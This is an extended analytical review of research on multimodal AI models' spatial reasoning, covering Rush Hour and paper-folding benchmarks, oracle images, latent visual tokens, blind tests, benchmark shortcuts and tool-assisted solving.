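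4.51 + 0.87d − 1.09 ≥ 4.96

This makes d at least about 1.8. The solver then checks whether anything stops B sooner, and does the same for the other cars.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than people when given pictures of the parking lots, but when given transcriptions, they did about as well as people do with the pictures. To solve a transcribed lot, a model has to understand the rules, find a sequence of moves, keep track of the cars and write the answer in the right format. General weakness in those skills is therefore a poor explanation for the models' failures on the pictures.

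Zeller and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is understanding and manipulating what is in the image. On the benchmark's project page, *mentis oculi* (2026), they go further and write that the result "proves that the failure stems from visual processing and planning". They presumably mean planning with images, since the text version requires planning too.

The transcription, though, removes the need to measure as well as the need to see. A person who looks at the lot and sees that B can't back out past E is judging distances and angles, and many people would count that as part of spatial reasoning. If it is, the text version leaves part of the ability untested, and the low score from pictures is evidence that the models lack that part.

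This lot doesn't require precise measurement. B stops more than a unit short of clearing the lane if it goes backward, and clears it by more than a unit if it goes forward. A solver's measurements would have to be off by over a tenth of the lot's width to make it choose the wrong direction. If other lots are similar, the models must be making large errors, such as missing a car or confusing the two ends of an arrow. The description also spells out the arrows. To find out which information helps, researchers could keep the picture and add one kind at a time, starting with the arrows.

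The transcription doesn't obviously test mental imagery either. It shows that the models can solve a different problem that has the same answers. Whether they use anything like imagery on the text is disputed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared text-only tasks that call for spatial imagery with ones that only involve manipulating symbols, and tested the effect of removing particular directions from a model's internal states. It concludes that multimodal models use vision-shaped structure even when a spatial problem is entirely in text. But *A failure of Imagination* (2026) concludes that such models fail to use visual representations for text, and adds that MentisOculi can't settle the question because nearly all of its tasks include an image.

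Text does not always close the gap with people either. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues tested models on 3,892 spatial questions given only as text, with distances and angles included. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.46%, while people scored 74.42%. The model beat people at judging motion (92.8% against 83%) but trailed them at mentally rotating objects described by coordinates (45% against 68%). Some of the shortfall may come from the text, since models wrote many of the descriptions from pictures and may have left things out. The Rush Hour descriptions are complete because they come from the program that made the puzzle. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro would do equally well on a transcribed form board or hinge puzzle, which the MentisOculi study did not test.

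### Separating perception from reasoning

Another approach is to show the same content in a different visual style. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on the same grids in two styles. One used full stops for empty cells and hash signs for filled cells, and the other showed the filled cells as plain squares. Both were images, so both went through the part of each model that processes pictures. Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of the cells right with the symbols, and Gemini got 84%. With the squares, all three fell to between 60% and 73%.

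Even the lower figures overstate how well the models did. Between 10.7% and 41.8% of the cells were filled, so a model that called every cell empty would get 58% right on the fullest grid and 89% on the emptiest. F1 is a stricter measure that gives no credit for correctly leaving cells empty. F1 scores were about 84% for Claude and ChatGPT in one style, but between 29% and 39% for all three models in the other. The grids held the same information in both styles, so reasoning can't explain the difference.

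Adding a picture can also lower a model's score. In a test from *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of puzzles from text alone, but only 2.8% when it was given the picture as well. The text was enough for the higher score, so the model must have handled the combination badly.

Image layout can also affect scores. In most of the MentisOculi puzzles, one image holds everything, including the answer options for paper folding, because video models accept only one starting image. *11PLUS-BENCH* tested whether a single image lowers scores by also giving models the question and each option as separate images. OpenAI's GPT models scored about 4 percentage points lower with the single image. Most of the closed models beat chance with separate images, but only o3 and o4-mini did with a single image. Some failures on crowded images may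 therefore come from trouble telling the parts of the image apart.

In the same study, experts annotated how much perception and reasoning each item needs. The researchers trained a program to predict from these annotations whether a given person or model would answer an item correctly. For most models, it did no better than chance. For people, given one item that a person got right and one that the same person got wrong, it could tell which was which 58% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers describe people's answers as highly predictable, which overstates this result.

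The researchers interpreted the models' unpredictability as a lack of structured spatial reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models often guessed, since nothing about an item predicts whether a guess will be right. The unpredictability also weakens the finding that models depend more than people on low-level factors such as image resolution, because the researchers ranked the factors using the same poor predictions.

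Two other methods try to identify the cause of each error directly. In *VRIQ* (2026), the model first describes the puzzle as if to someone who can't see it, then solves it. The researchers use the description to help decide whether perception or reasoning failed. This works best when the picture is easy to put into words. Few people could accurately describe a lot full of tilted cars, so a poor description wouldn't show that a model had misperceived it. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers to the same question with the picture, with a text version and with neither. If the model solves an item from text but not from the picture, the problem is probably perception. If it fails both ways, the problem is probably reasoning or the rules. Zeller and colleagues compare overall accuracy in the two formats, which is less informative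 than matching the results lot by lot.

### Correct pictures of every step

Unified models, which can draw as they reason, have an extra way to fail, because they may draw the wrong thing. Zeller and colleagues tested this by replacing the models' own drawings with oracle images, which are correct pictures of the puzzle after each step. The effect depended on the puzzle:

- On the form board, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image rose far above chance and above their text-only counterparts.
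- On hinge folding and paper folding, the oracle images only brought them level with those counterparts.
- On the two planning puzzles, the images helped little or not at all, and the models still didn't reliably beat chance.

With correct drawings, the models scored higher on some puzzles but still scored low on others. The researchers conclude that the models had been making errors in their own drawings and also failed to interpret correct ones.

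The second conclusion is more striking than it first appears, because the oracle images give away the answer. On the form board, each image adds one correct piece, so the last one shows the outline filled with exactly the pieces the solver has to name. In Rush Hour, the images show the parking lot after every move, so the solver only has to compare each picture with the one before, see which car has moved and check its arrow. Neither puzzle then requires planning, so a model that still fails must be missing the differences between pictures, unable to name them, or ignoring the pictures.

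The models may well be ignoring the oracle images, which correctly show the puzzle after each successive move. The researchers told the models only that the images "correspond to intermediate images in the reasoning process" and that the models must use them. They didn't say that the images were correct, or that each one showed the puzzle after one more move. In a different experiment, with solved examples, they labelled every picture with the move that produced it. Adding labels such as "this is the lot after the first move" to the oracle images would be an easy way to check whether the missing explanation matters.

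Two other results suggest that poor instructions aren't the full explanation. Showing the oracle images one at a time, instead of all together, brought no major improvement. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which can only write text, also gained significantly more from the oracle images than the unified models, which can generate images too, so some models can evidently use correct pictures. The weakness seems to lie in the unified models, whose makers may have given up some skill at reading images, though the same pattern could appear if the models respond differently to a vague prompt.

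An earlier test of the same kind also gave mixed results. In *Unfolding Spatial Cognition*, Li, Bigverdi and colleagues (2025) introduced the STARE benchmark and gave people and models the intermediate pictures but not the last one, which would have shown the answer. Two undergraduates, already accurate without the pictures, answered 7.5 seconds faster on average with them. GPT-4o gained 11.5 points on transformations of flat shapes and lost 1 point on tangrams. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 23 points on tangrams, but it had started at 39.8 on a yes-or-no task where guessing scores about 50, so much of its gain only brought it up to chance. These models are from 2024 and early 2025.

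### Moves in words and moves in pictures

A unified model working on Rush Hour gives two answers, a list of moves and a series of pictures. If the model were reasoning with its pictures, the two should agree. Zeller and colleagues adapted their video-scoring program to extract moves from the pictures, then checked which puzzles each model solved in words and which in pictures.

Models reportedly solve largely different puzzles when they answer in text than when they answer with pictures. At level 1, about half of the solved puzzles were solved in only one format, and picture answers solved puzzles that text answers missed. From level 2 onward, text answers did much better. Gemini 3 Pro Image had nearly twice the text accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but its text and picture answers disagreed on a larger share of puzzles.

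The finding that half of the solved lots are solved in only one way is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a model solves 20 of 30 lots in pictures and 10 in words, and all 10 are among the 20. Half of the solved lots are then solved in only one way, even though the model solves no lot in words that it fails in pictures. The figure would also be one half if the model solved two-thirds of the lots in each way and its success in one were independent of its success in the other. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the number of lots solved in both ways and the number expected under independence.

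Each level 1 puzzle is solved by a single move of the red car, so a model only has to draw the car leaving and write "R forward" or "R backward". In the lot with tilted cars, the red car faces away from the exit, so the right word is "backward". A model could draw the correct move and still write the wrong word because it confused the direction of the arrow with the direction of the exit. It would then have misapplied the naming rule, which would be weak evidence about whether it can picture the car moving. Sorting the level 1 errors by whether the model named the right car would show how common this is.

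### Hidden image-like tokens

Mirage, the method that inserts picture-like vectors between a model's words, is one way to reason with images without drawing them. Latent Sketchpad is similar, but it comes with a decoder that can turn its vectors into viewable sketches. Zeller and colleagues fine-tuned one model with each method on the same 1,000 parking lots. To find out whether these vectors, or hidden tokens, add anything to the training itself, they also trained both models with text only. The table gives the number of lots each version solved, out of 30 at each level:

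| Level | Mirage, text only | Mirage, hidden tokens | Latent Sketchpad, text only | Latent Sketchpad, hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 | 23 | 20 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All 150 | 88 | 85 | 63 | 50 |

With Mirage, the model with hidden tokens solved 85 of the 150 lots and the text-only model solved 88, so the tokens made no detectable difference. With Latent Sketchpad, the hidden-token model solved 50 and the text-only model solved 63. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that the tokens hurt performance. The hidden-token models had advantages in training, including correct intermediate pictures and more training time. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the two methods, because the Latent Sketchpad model had 7 billion parameters and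 the Mirage model had 32 billion.

After training on 1,000 examples, a text-only 2025 model, with no drawings or hidden pictures, solved 28 of 30 lots at level 2, so the type of model can't be why untrained models fail at that level. The training may have taught the model to read the cars and arrows, or it may have taught a habit such as moving whichever car is in the lane and then the red one. The drop to 5 of 30 at level 5 fits such a habit, though a model that really was planning would also struggle more with harder lots.

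To study why hidden tokens help so little, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, took four models that use them and replaced the tokens with zeros, random noise or tokens made from an unrelated picture, or skipped them altogether. On two benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement that left its accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. Some replacements did hurt, and one version of the Monet model fell from 76% to 41% on a third benchmark when its tokens were replaced with zeros. But one harmless replacement is enough to show that a model doesn't need its own tokens to reach its usual score.

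They blame the training data. Most of the pictures behind the hidden tokens were crops of the original image, which told the models nothing they couldn't already see. So they built a task where an intermediate picture would be useful. The model sees a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and has to apply the same rotation to another shape, choosing from four options. After training on 4,000 examples, it scored as follows:

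| Hidden tokens at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Made from the correct intermediate picture | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Made from a random intermediate picture | 30% |
| Zeros | 25% |

Guessing scores 25%, and a model trained with blank placeholders instead of tokens scored 34%. The model trained with tokens could use a good intermediate picture but couldn't produce one. Its own tokens were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, so they carried almost no information about each puzzle. The experiment separates producing a picture from interpreting one more cleanly than the oracle images in MentisOculi do, because the model had learned in training what the tokens were for.

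Other studies mostly agree. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the model did worse than text-only guessing when its only input was Monet's hidden tokens, though this test used just 30 questions. In *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026), removing the text between the hidden tokens affected the answers more than removing the tokens. *UniVLR* (2026) is an exception. Zeroing that model's tokens lowered its accuracy on one benchmark from 58.8% to 53.2%. The loss was under 6 points even though UniVLR writes no reasoning in text and can only work things out in those tokens.

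### Training a model to need the picture

Nobody had trained the unified models in MentisOculi to draw the steps of these puzzles. Zeller and colleagues write that visual thought is "currently ineffective", and expect dedicated training data will be needed to change this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, tried such training with BAGEL, an open unified model. They fine-tuned versions on the same tasks with different kinds of worked solution, which recorded the state of the puzzle in words or symbols, in a drawing after each step, or not at all.

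Drawing helped on paper folding, where it matched the accuracy of the verbal version with less than a quarter of the training examples. It also helped the model track a bouncing ball and predict how a stack of cubes looks from a new side. The model's verbal versions of the new view were almost never right, while its drawings had the right shape more than half the time. Drawing gave no clear advantage on mazes or on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid.

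BAGEL might reason poorly in words because it is an image generator. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the same verbal solutions. Qwen2.5-VL is built on the same language model and reads images, but it writes only text. It did about as well as the version of BAGEL trained on those solutions and worse than the version that drew.

For the mazes, researchers trained small programs to read the position in the maze from BAGEL's internal states while it reasoned without stating any coordinates. The programs could partly do this before BAGEL had any maze training, and almost perfectly afterward, so the model was tracking its position without drawing it or writing it down. A model that gains nothing from drawing may therefore already have the information, rather than lack the ability to work it out.

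These results fit the oracle-image experiment, where correct pictures helped more with pieces and folds than with planning. They don't show that a model trained this way would do well on MentisOculi. Most of the test puzzles matched the training puzzles in kind and size, although drawing kept an advantage of about 10 points on stacks of six cubes, which were larger than any in training.

Training on drawings may not be enough if the model can find the answer without them. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) notes that a unified architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a model uses its intermediate images to reason. One remedy is to hide part of the input during training. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) describes a method that masks some views of a scene, so that the model can recover the missing evidence only from a picture it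 generates itself. Viveiros and colleagues found a similar effect with hidden tokens. After training with the relevant part of the image masked, their model scored 75% with correct tokens and about 60% with useless ones. Without masking, the kind of token made no difference.

### Prompts, longer reasoning and tools

If a model has an ability that the standard test doesn't bring out, better instructions or more time might reveal it. Zeller and colleagues tried four such aids on Rush Hour and concluded that none gave systematic gains. Their results fit that conclusion, but none of the tests rules out that such aids could help.

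The first kind of help was a set of solved examples, one from each level. They didn't systematically improve results beyond level 1, and including pictures of the steps made no difference. Some models may have misunderstood the arrows or the answer format, which a few examples can clear up. That would explain an improvement limited to level 1, since a few examples can't teach a model to plan.

The second was a better prompt. A program called OpenEvolve rewrote the instructions over 50 rounds, and the best version did no better than the original. That version wrongly tells the model that "each vehicle is either horizontal or vertical" and that vehicles never move diagonally, although most of the cars in MentisOculi are tilted and move diagonally. It also forbids the model to show any reasoning. A search that settles on false instructions probably had too few puzzles, or too noisy a score,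 to tell good prompts from bad ones. A model that relied on the angles of the cars should have done worse when told that every car was horizontal or vertical. It did about as well as before, which suggests that it wasn't using the angles much to begin with.

The third aid, a larger reasoning budget, made no consistent difference to GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro on any of the five puzzles. With only 30 answers in each of the two sets compared at each level, even a rise from 30% to 45% would usually be indistinguishable from chance, but a gain that large would stand out in results pooled over the five levels. The results are therefore good evidence against a large overall benefit, but weak evidence against a modest one or one confined to a particular level.

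The last was the Python tool, which GPT-5.1 had used mostly for editing the picture. The researchers ran this test and the prompt search at a low reasoning setting, and they tested the high setting without the tool. They didn't try the tool at the high setting, which is the combination most likely to work. The cars are coloured rectangles on a plain background, so a short program could find each one and measure its centre and angle. Its output would be close to the text description that GPT-5.1 already uses to solve the lots about as well as people do. The program would still have to read the arrows, which are harder to pick out than the colours. A model with time to write the program and check its measurements against the picture might score far higher on the same items without any change in its vision.

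## What a high score can show

A model that wrote a program to measure the cars could score far higher on Rush Hour without seeing any better, so high scores need as much explaining as low ones. The argument from a high score mirrors the argument from a low one:

1. The model solves most of the puzzles.
2. A model that couldn't reason about space would fail most of them.
3. So the model can reason about space.

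Step 2 is false if there is an easier way to get the answers. The model may rely on the wording of the question, recall the item from memory, exploit patterns in how the puzzles were generated, or use a program to do the geometry. It may also choose the correct option through nonsensical reasoning.

### Answering without the image

In a blind test, a model answers a benchmark's questions without seeing the images. If it still does well, its score can't come from the pictures. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite an early example from 2016 on Visual7W, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs. Models that read only the question and the answer options were competitive with models that also saw the photograph.

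In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks, but left out the images and didn't mention that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They also tended to describe pictures that weren't there. On a separate set of 200 questions with missing images, every model tested did so confidently more than 60% of the time.

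Saying that models keep 70–80% of their score without images understates how much the images matter, because random guessing would also keep part of the score. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without. Random guessing would score 20%, about a third of 61.5%. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy the images added. But their own results include an exception, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points.

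The wording of a blind test affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns that it ignores when told to guess. The model may also just be more cautious when guessing. Either way, a designer who only runs the test that tells the model the image is missing will underestimate how well the questions can be answered without the images.

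Asadi and colleagues propose to clean a benchmark by discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions. The rule is too harsh because it also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so even a test that needed its images would lose about half of its questions. The remaining questions are also ones that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them with the images restored, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, and they don't claim that models never use images.

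Removing clues from the text may not stop models from scoring well without the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some answers given without the image come from patterns in the wording, while others come from an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist. Rewriting the questions would address only the first kind. This distinction is a hypothesis that still needs causal tests. It matters less for puzzles than for X-rays, because an imagined X-ray can resemble a typical one, but a model that imagines a folded sheet will choose the right answer about as often as by guessing.

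### Training a blind model on the test

A blind test measures how well a model answers without the images, but a model trained on the questions might do much better. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the large multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

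Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a check that designers can run before releasing a benchmark. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Remove the images and keep the questions, answer options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
3. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the parts, including their answers.
4. Score it on the part it hasn't seen. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the answer is.
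5. Repeat until every part has been the unseen one, then average the scores.

Comparing this average with the same model's score before training shows how much a solver could gain from learning the benchmark's patterns:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms shown in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice questions only | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
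| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (college subjects), multiple-choice questions only | 34.2 | 33.6 |

On VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, the answer is books 60 times out of 64. Some objects, such as dishwashers, hardly vary in size, so a solver can estimate their size without watching the video.

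An ordinary blind test, in which a model answers without the images, would have missed the problem with VSI-Bench, because its multiple-choice questions look as sound as MMStar's before training. A blind test does reveal a problem with MMMU. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from general knowledge, although training on the questions did not improve accuracy.

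Models under evaluation don't normally have access to the test's answers, so 42.7 indicates a weakness in the benchmark and doesn't measure how much any model exploits it. A model can still learn the patterns from training questions made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small video model, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first gain would probably have concluded that the model's spatial understanding had improved.

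They then made a smaller version of the benchmark, using hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, and removing the same number of questions at random didn't widen it. Some shortcuts remain, since training still raised the blind score on the smaller version from 20.3 to 32.0. The researchers didn't rerun the stress test on the smaller version. The rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

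### What a picture puzzle can still give away

Puzzles such as paper folding are hard to answer without the picture, because only the picture changes from one item to the next. In MentisOculi, the text explains the rules and the answer format, which are the same for every paper-folding item. A model given only the text could learn only which letter is correct most often. If the designer makes each of the five letters correct for six of the 30 items at a level, always choosing the same letter scores 20%, the same as chance. If the correct letters are random, the most common one will be right for about nine of the 30 items, but a model would have to see the answers to know which letter it was.

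A model could gain more in the other puzzles from knowing which answers are common. In every level 1 parking lot, the red car leaves in a single move, so the answer is either "R forward" or "R backward". If the car faces the exit in half of the lots, a model that always answered "R backward" without seeing the images would solve half of them. That is better than the 41% expected from six random moves in a lot with six vehicles, so the model could score above the published baseline.

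The hinge-folding generator discards chains that leave too little area visible. This would tend to remove 270-degree turns more often than 90-degree ones, because a 270-degree turn can put one square on top of another. A blind model that always answered 90 would then beat the chance score of one in three. The stress test could measure both leaks well, because a generator can supply thousands of training items, whereas most benchmarks have only the released test.

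Removing the whole picture can't reveal clues within it because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a test that leaves out part of the input can't detect flaws that involve that part. For example, the right sheet may be the one most like the other four, or the areas of the form board pieces may add up in only one way. To find such clues, a designer has to hide only part of the picture, such as by covering the folds and leaving the five sheets. The drawing program can also leave clues in the image files. If it drew the correct sheet with a different routine from the wrong ones, the lines might differ slightly in thickness. People wouldn't notice, but a small image classifier trained on the sheets alone could.

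Distant objects usually appear higher in a photograph than near ones, so a solver can often answer questions about depth without judging any distances. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted CV-Bench's 600 depth questions by whether they fit this pattern. It held for 363 questions and failed for 65, and in the other 172 the two objects were at nearly the same height. A solver that always called the higher object farther away, and guessed when the heights were close, would score about 75%.

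Models seem to use height this way. On EmbSpatial-Bench, another set of spatial questions, Qwen3-VL-235B was right on 73.3% of the depth questions that fit the pattern and 41.7% of those that broke it. To rule out other differences between the questions, Min and colleagues generated pictures of a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, which let them move an object up or down in the picture without changing its distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model was largely following a rule about height, though its average of 0.57 alone would have suggested a weak sense of depth.

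### Familiar items and familiar generators

Psychologists have used the printed Paper Folding Test for more than sixty years, so its 20 items and their answers may be in models' training data. Newer benchmarks face the same risk once they are public. One example is ConceptARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) write in *ConceptARC at Scale* that nobody can rule out contamination.

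Their remedy is a generator that combines a layout, a way of picking out objects and an action, such as "recolour the objects inside the rectangle", into a short program that can produce any number of examples of the same rule. They made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to models as text. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average, solving 63.5% of the grids, but the best model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

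The models did better on complete sets than the low figure suggests. If every grid were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that solved 63.5% of the grids would solve all ten in a set only 1% of the time (0.635¹⁰). The models evidently had some rules fully right. For the rest, they may have had a rule that works on most grids, or the right rule and an occasional slip in applying it. Designers of paper-folding puzzles could use the same method by showing the same folds with ten different punches. A solver who can undo the folds should get nearly all of them right, while one who picks the sheet that looks roughly right should get only some.

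New puzzles stop a model from remembering answers, but it can still learn habits that suit the way a generator builds its puzzles, such as clearing the red car's lane and then moving the red car. That may be why the text-only model trained on parking-lot puzzles did well on the easier ones and badly on the harder ones, as JigShape's fine-tuned models did.

A model trained on a generator's output can still score poorly on new items from that generator. Mondorf and colleagues tested two models trained from scratch on their generated data, and the models averaged only 17.6% and 7.4%. A generator with many combinations of layouts and actions may be much harder to exploit than one that makes a single kind of puzzle.

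Researchers can test what a trained model has learned by changing the puzzles so that habits from training no longer work but the ability itself still does. For example, they can leave a difficulty level out of training. If a model trains on parking-lot puzzles that take up to three moves and then solves ones that take five, it has learned something that extends to longer solutions. Puzzles that take more moves also tend to have more cars, so the longer puzzles should have the same number of cars as the training ones. Otherwise, a failure could be due to clutter.

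A rule change tests whether the model works out the consequences of the rules it reads. The solution to the 4×4 lot was "B left, A down, R right", because each vehicle slides until it touches something. If the instructions instead limit every move to one square, B must go left twice before A has room, so a model that repeats the old solution fails at its second move. A solver who understood the original puzzle should adjust quickly.

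A rendering change alters how a puzzle looks but keeps its solution, as when Geirhos and colleagues turned a parking lot into a metal puzzle box. If the score holds up, the model wasn't relying on the colours and outlines of its training pictures. A drop is harder to interpret, since the model may be unable to make out the new style. Asking an easy question about the same picture, such as which car is closest to the exit, would help show whether that is the cause.

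### When a program does part of the work

A model with tools can also solve a puzzle by converting the picture into coordinates and running a program on them. The program would be a breadth-first search for Rush Hour and a simulator that tracks the paper for folding puzzles.

In *FoldingAgent* (Moriya, Raab and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal language model is given a series of photographs of someone folding origami and has to recover the folds. It can tell a simulator to fold, unfold, turn or flip the paper, and look at a drawing of the result. A separate copy of the model, called the critic, compares the drawing with the photograph and lists the differences. If the sequence has gone wrong, the model can return to an earlier step and try again.

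On five randomly chosen sequences, they compared this system with a plain version in which the model receives two successive photographs and the current crease pattern, and writes out the next pattern itself. These are the sequences each version completed:

| Model | Plain | With simulator and checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

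A system can complete a sequence without folding it correctly. In the main test, the full system completed all 27 sequences, but its final folded shapes averaged 0.39 on a similarity scale that gives 0.3 to an output that isn't valid folded paper. It scored much higher on other similarity measures, including 0.90 for crease structure. The counts in the table also seem inconsistent with the main test, where the plain version using Gemini completed 96% of the sequences although only 8% of its steps were valid, so the smaller comparison must count completion more strictly. The tools still helped every model, raising average similarity on the five sequences from 0.37–0.55 to 0.73–0.79.

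Feedback can help a great deal even when the model doesn't have to interpret images. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tests models on logic puzzles such as sudoku, with the boards written as text. In the direct version, the model gives the full solution at once. In the agentic version, it makes moves one at a time and can ask a program which rule it has broken and where. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% in the direct version and 56.0% in the agentic version. Waugh also reports 27.0% for the direct version, but that figure covers all 300 puzzles in the benchmark, so it isn't comparable with the 56.0%.

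The gain from solving puzzles agentically was smaller when the model used extended reasoning. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of 30 puzzles directly and 9 agentically. With it, the model's score on the 84 puzzles rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. The checks seem to partly substitute for extended reasoning. The agentic attempts also took a median of 29 turns and 17 minutes, so part of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the feedback.

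One argument for counting a score achieved with tools as evidence of spatial ability is that people use aids too. The ETS instructions for the form board suggested sketching, and few people would say that an engineer who uses drawing software lacks spatial ability. Choosing the right representation and filling it in correctly is also a skill. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that Python tools raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on pictures of ConceptARC puzzles from 5.6% to 29.2%. When the puzzles were given as text, o3 scored about 76% with or without tools, so the tools mostly helped it to read the grids.

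When a model solves a puzzle with the help of a program, the program may supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. In FoldingAgent, the simulator reflects the paper across the crease and works out which layers move, which is what the solver of a paper-folding test is supposed to imagine. The model still has to recognise which fold the person in the photographs made, but that is a different ability from predicting the fold's result.

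A high score with tools is good evidence that the whole system can do the job, as long as the simulator covers it. It is little evidence that the model can visualise a fold without a simulator, and a model that depends on one will fail on materials or moves that the simulator lacks. Researchers should report scores with and without tools on the same items, as Waugh does, and say what the tools compute.

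### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A model can also get the right answer without tools and without solving the intended problem. Beger and colleagues asked models to produce the new grid for each ConceptARC puzzle and state the rule behind it. In one puzzle, the rule is to output the colour in the middle. The text version represents colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This fit the examples and gave the right answer, but it would make no sense to someone looking at the colours. A text version of a puzzle can therefore create shortcuts that the picture doesn't have, which is a reason to interpret transcription tests carefully.

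When the same researchers gave the models pictures instead of text, the models often stated the intended rule but then produced the wrong grid. Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rules on text and understated it on pictures.

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning on a larger scale, using 899 questions about photographs. Nearly all are yes-or-no questions, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Each photograph has a scene graph, a list made by people of the objects and how they relate. Nine models wrote out their reasoning before answering. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also acted as the judge, comparing each model's reasoning with the scene graph and rating its faithfulness from 0 to 1. The shortcut rate is the share of correct answers whose reasoning scored 0.5 or less.

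Some of those answers may just be lucky guesses. If a model knows some answers and tosses a coin for the rest, it will guess right about as often as it guesses wrong, so the number of lucky answers roughly equals the number of wrong ones. The last column gives the share of correct answers that would be lucky on that assumption:

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut rate | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
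| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on SpatialChain | 85.0% | 22% | 18% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 58% | 23% |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 39% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 25% | 39% |

Luck could explain the entire shortcut rate of GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, but not the rates of InternVL3.5-4B, GLM-4.1-9B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of these three models' correct answers came with reasoning that doesn't match the photograph, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

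The faithfulness ratings are uncertain. On 198 items that people also rated, the judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.49, and the human raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.44. A second judge, GPT-5.6, was stricter throughout but put the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a special case because it rated its own reasoning. That reasoning was also only about a third as long as the reference, and a judge can't give credit for steps that a model didn't write down.

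Sousa and colleagues also note that the scene graphs may contain errors and that they record relations such as "left of" but not distances. They add that the reference explanations, written by another Claude model, had to reach the right answer but may include wrong steps.

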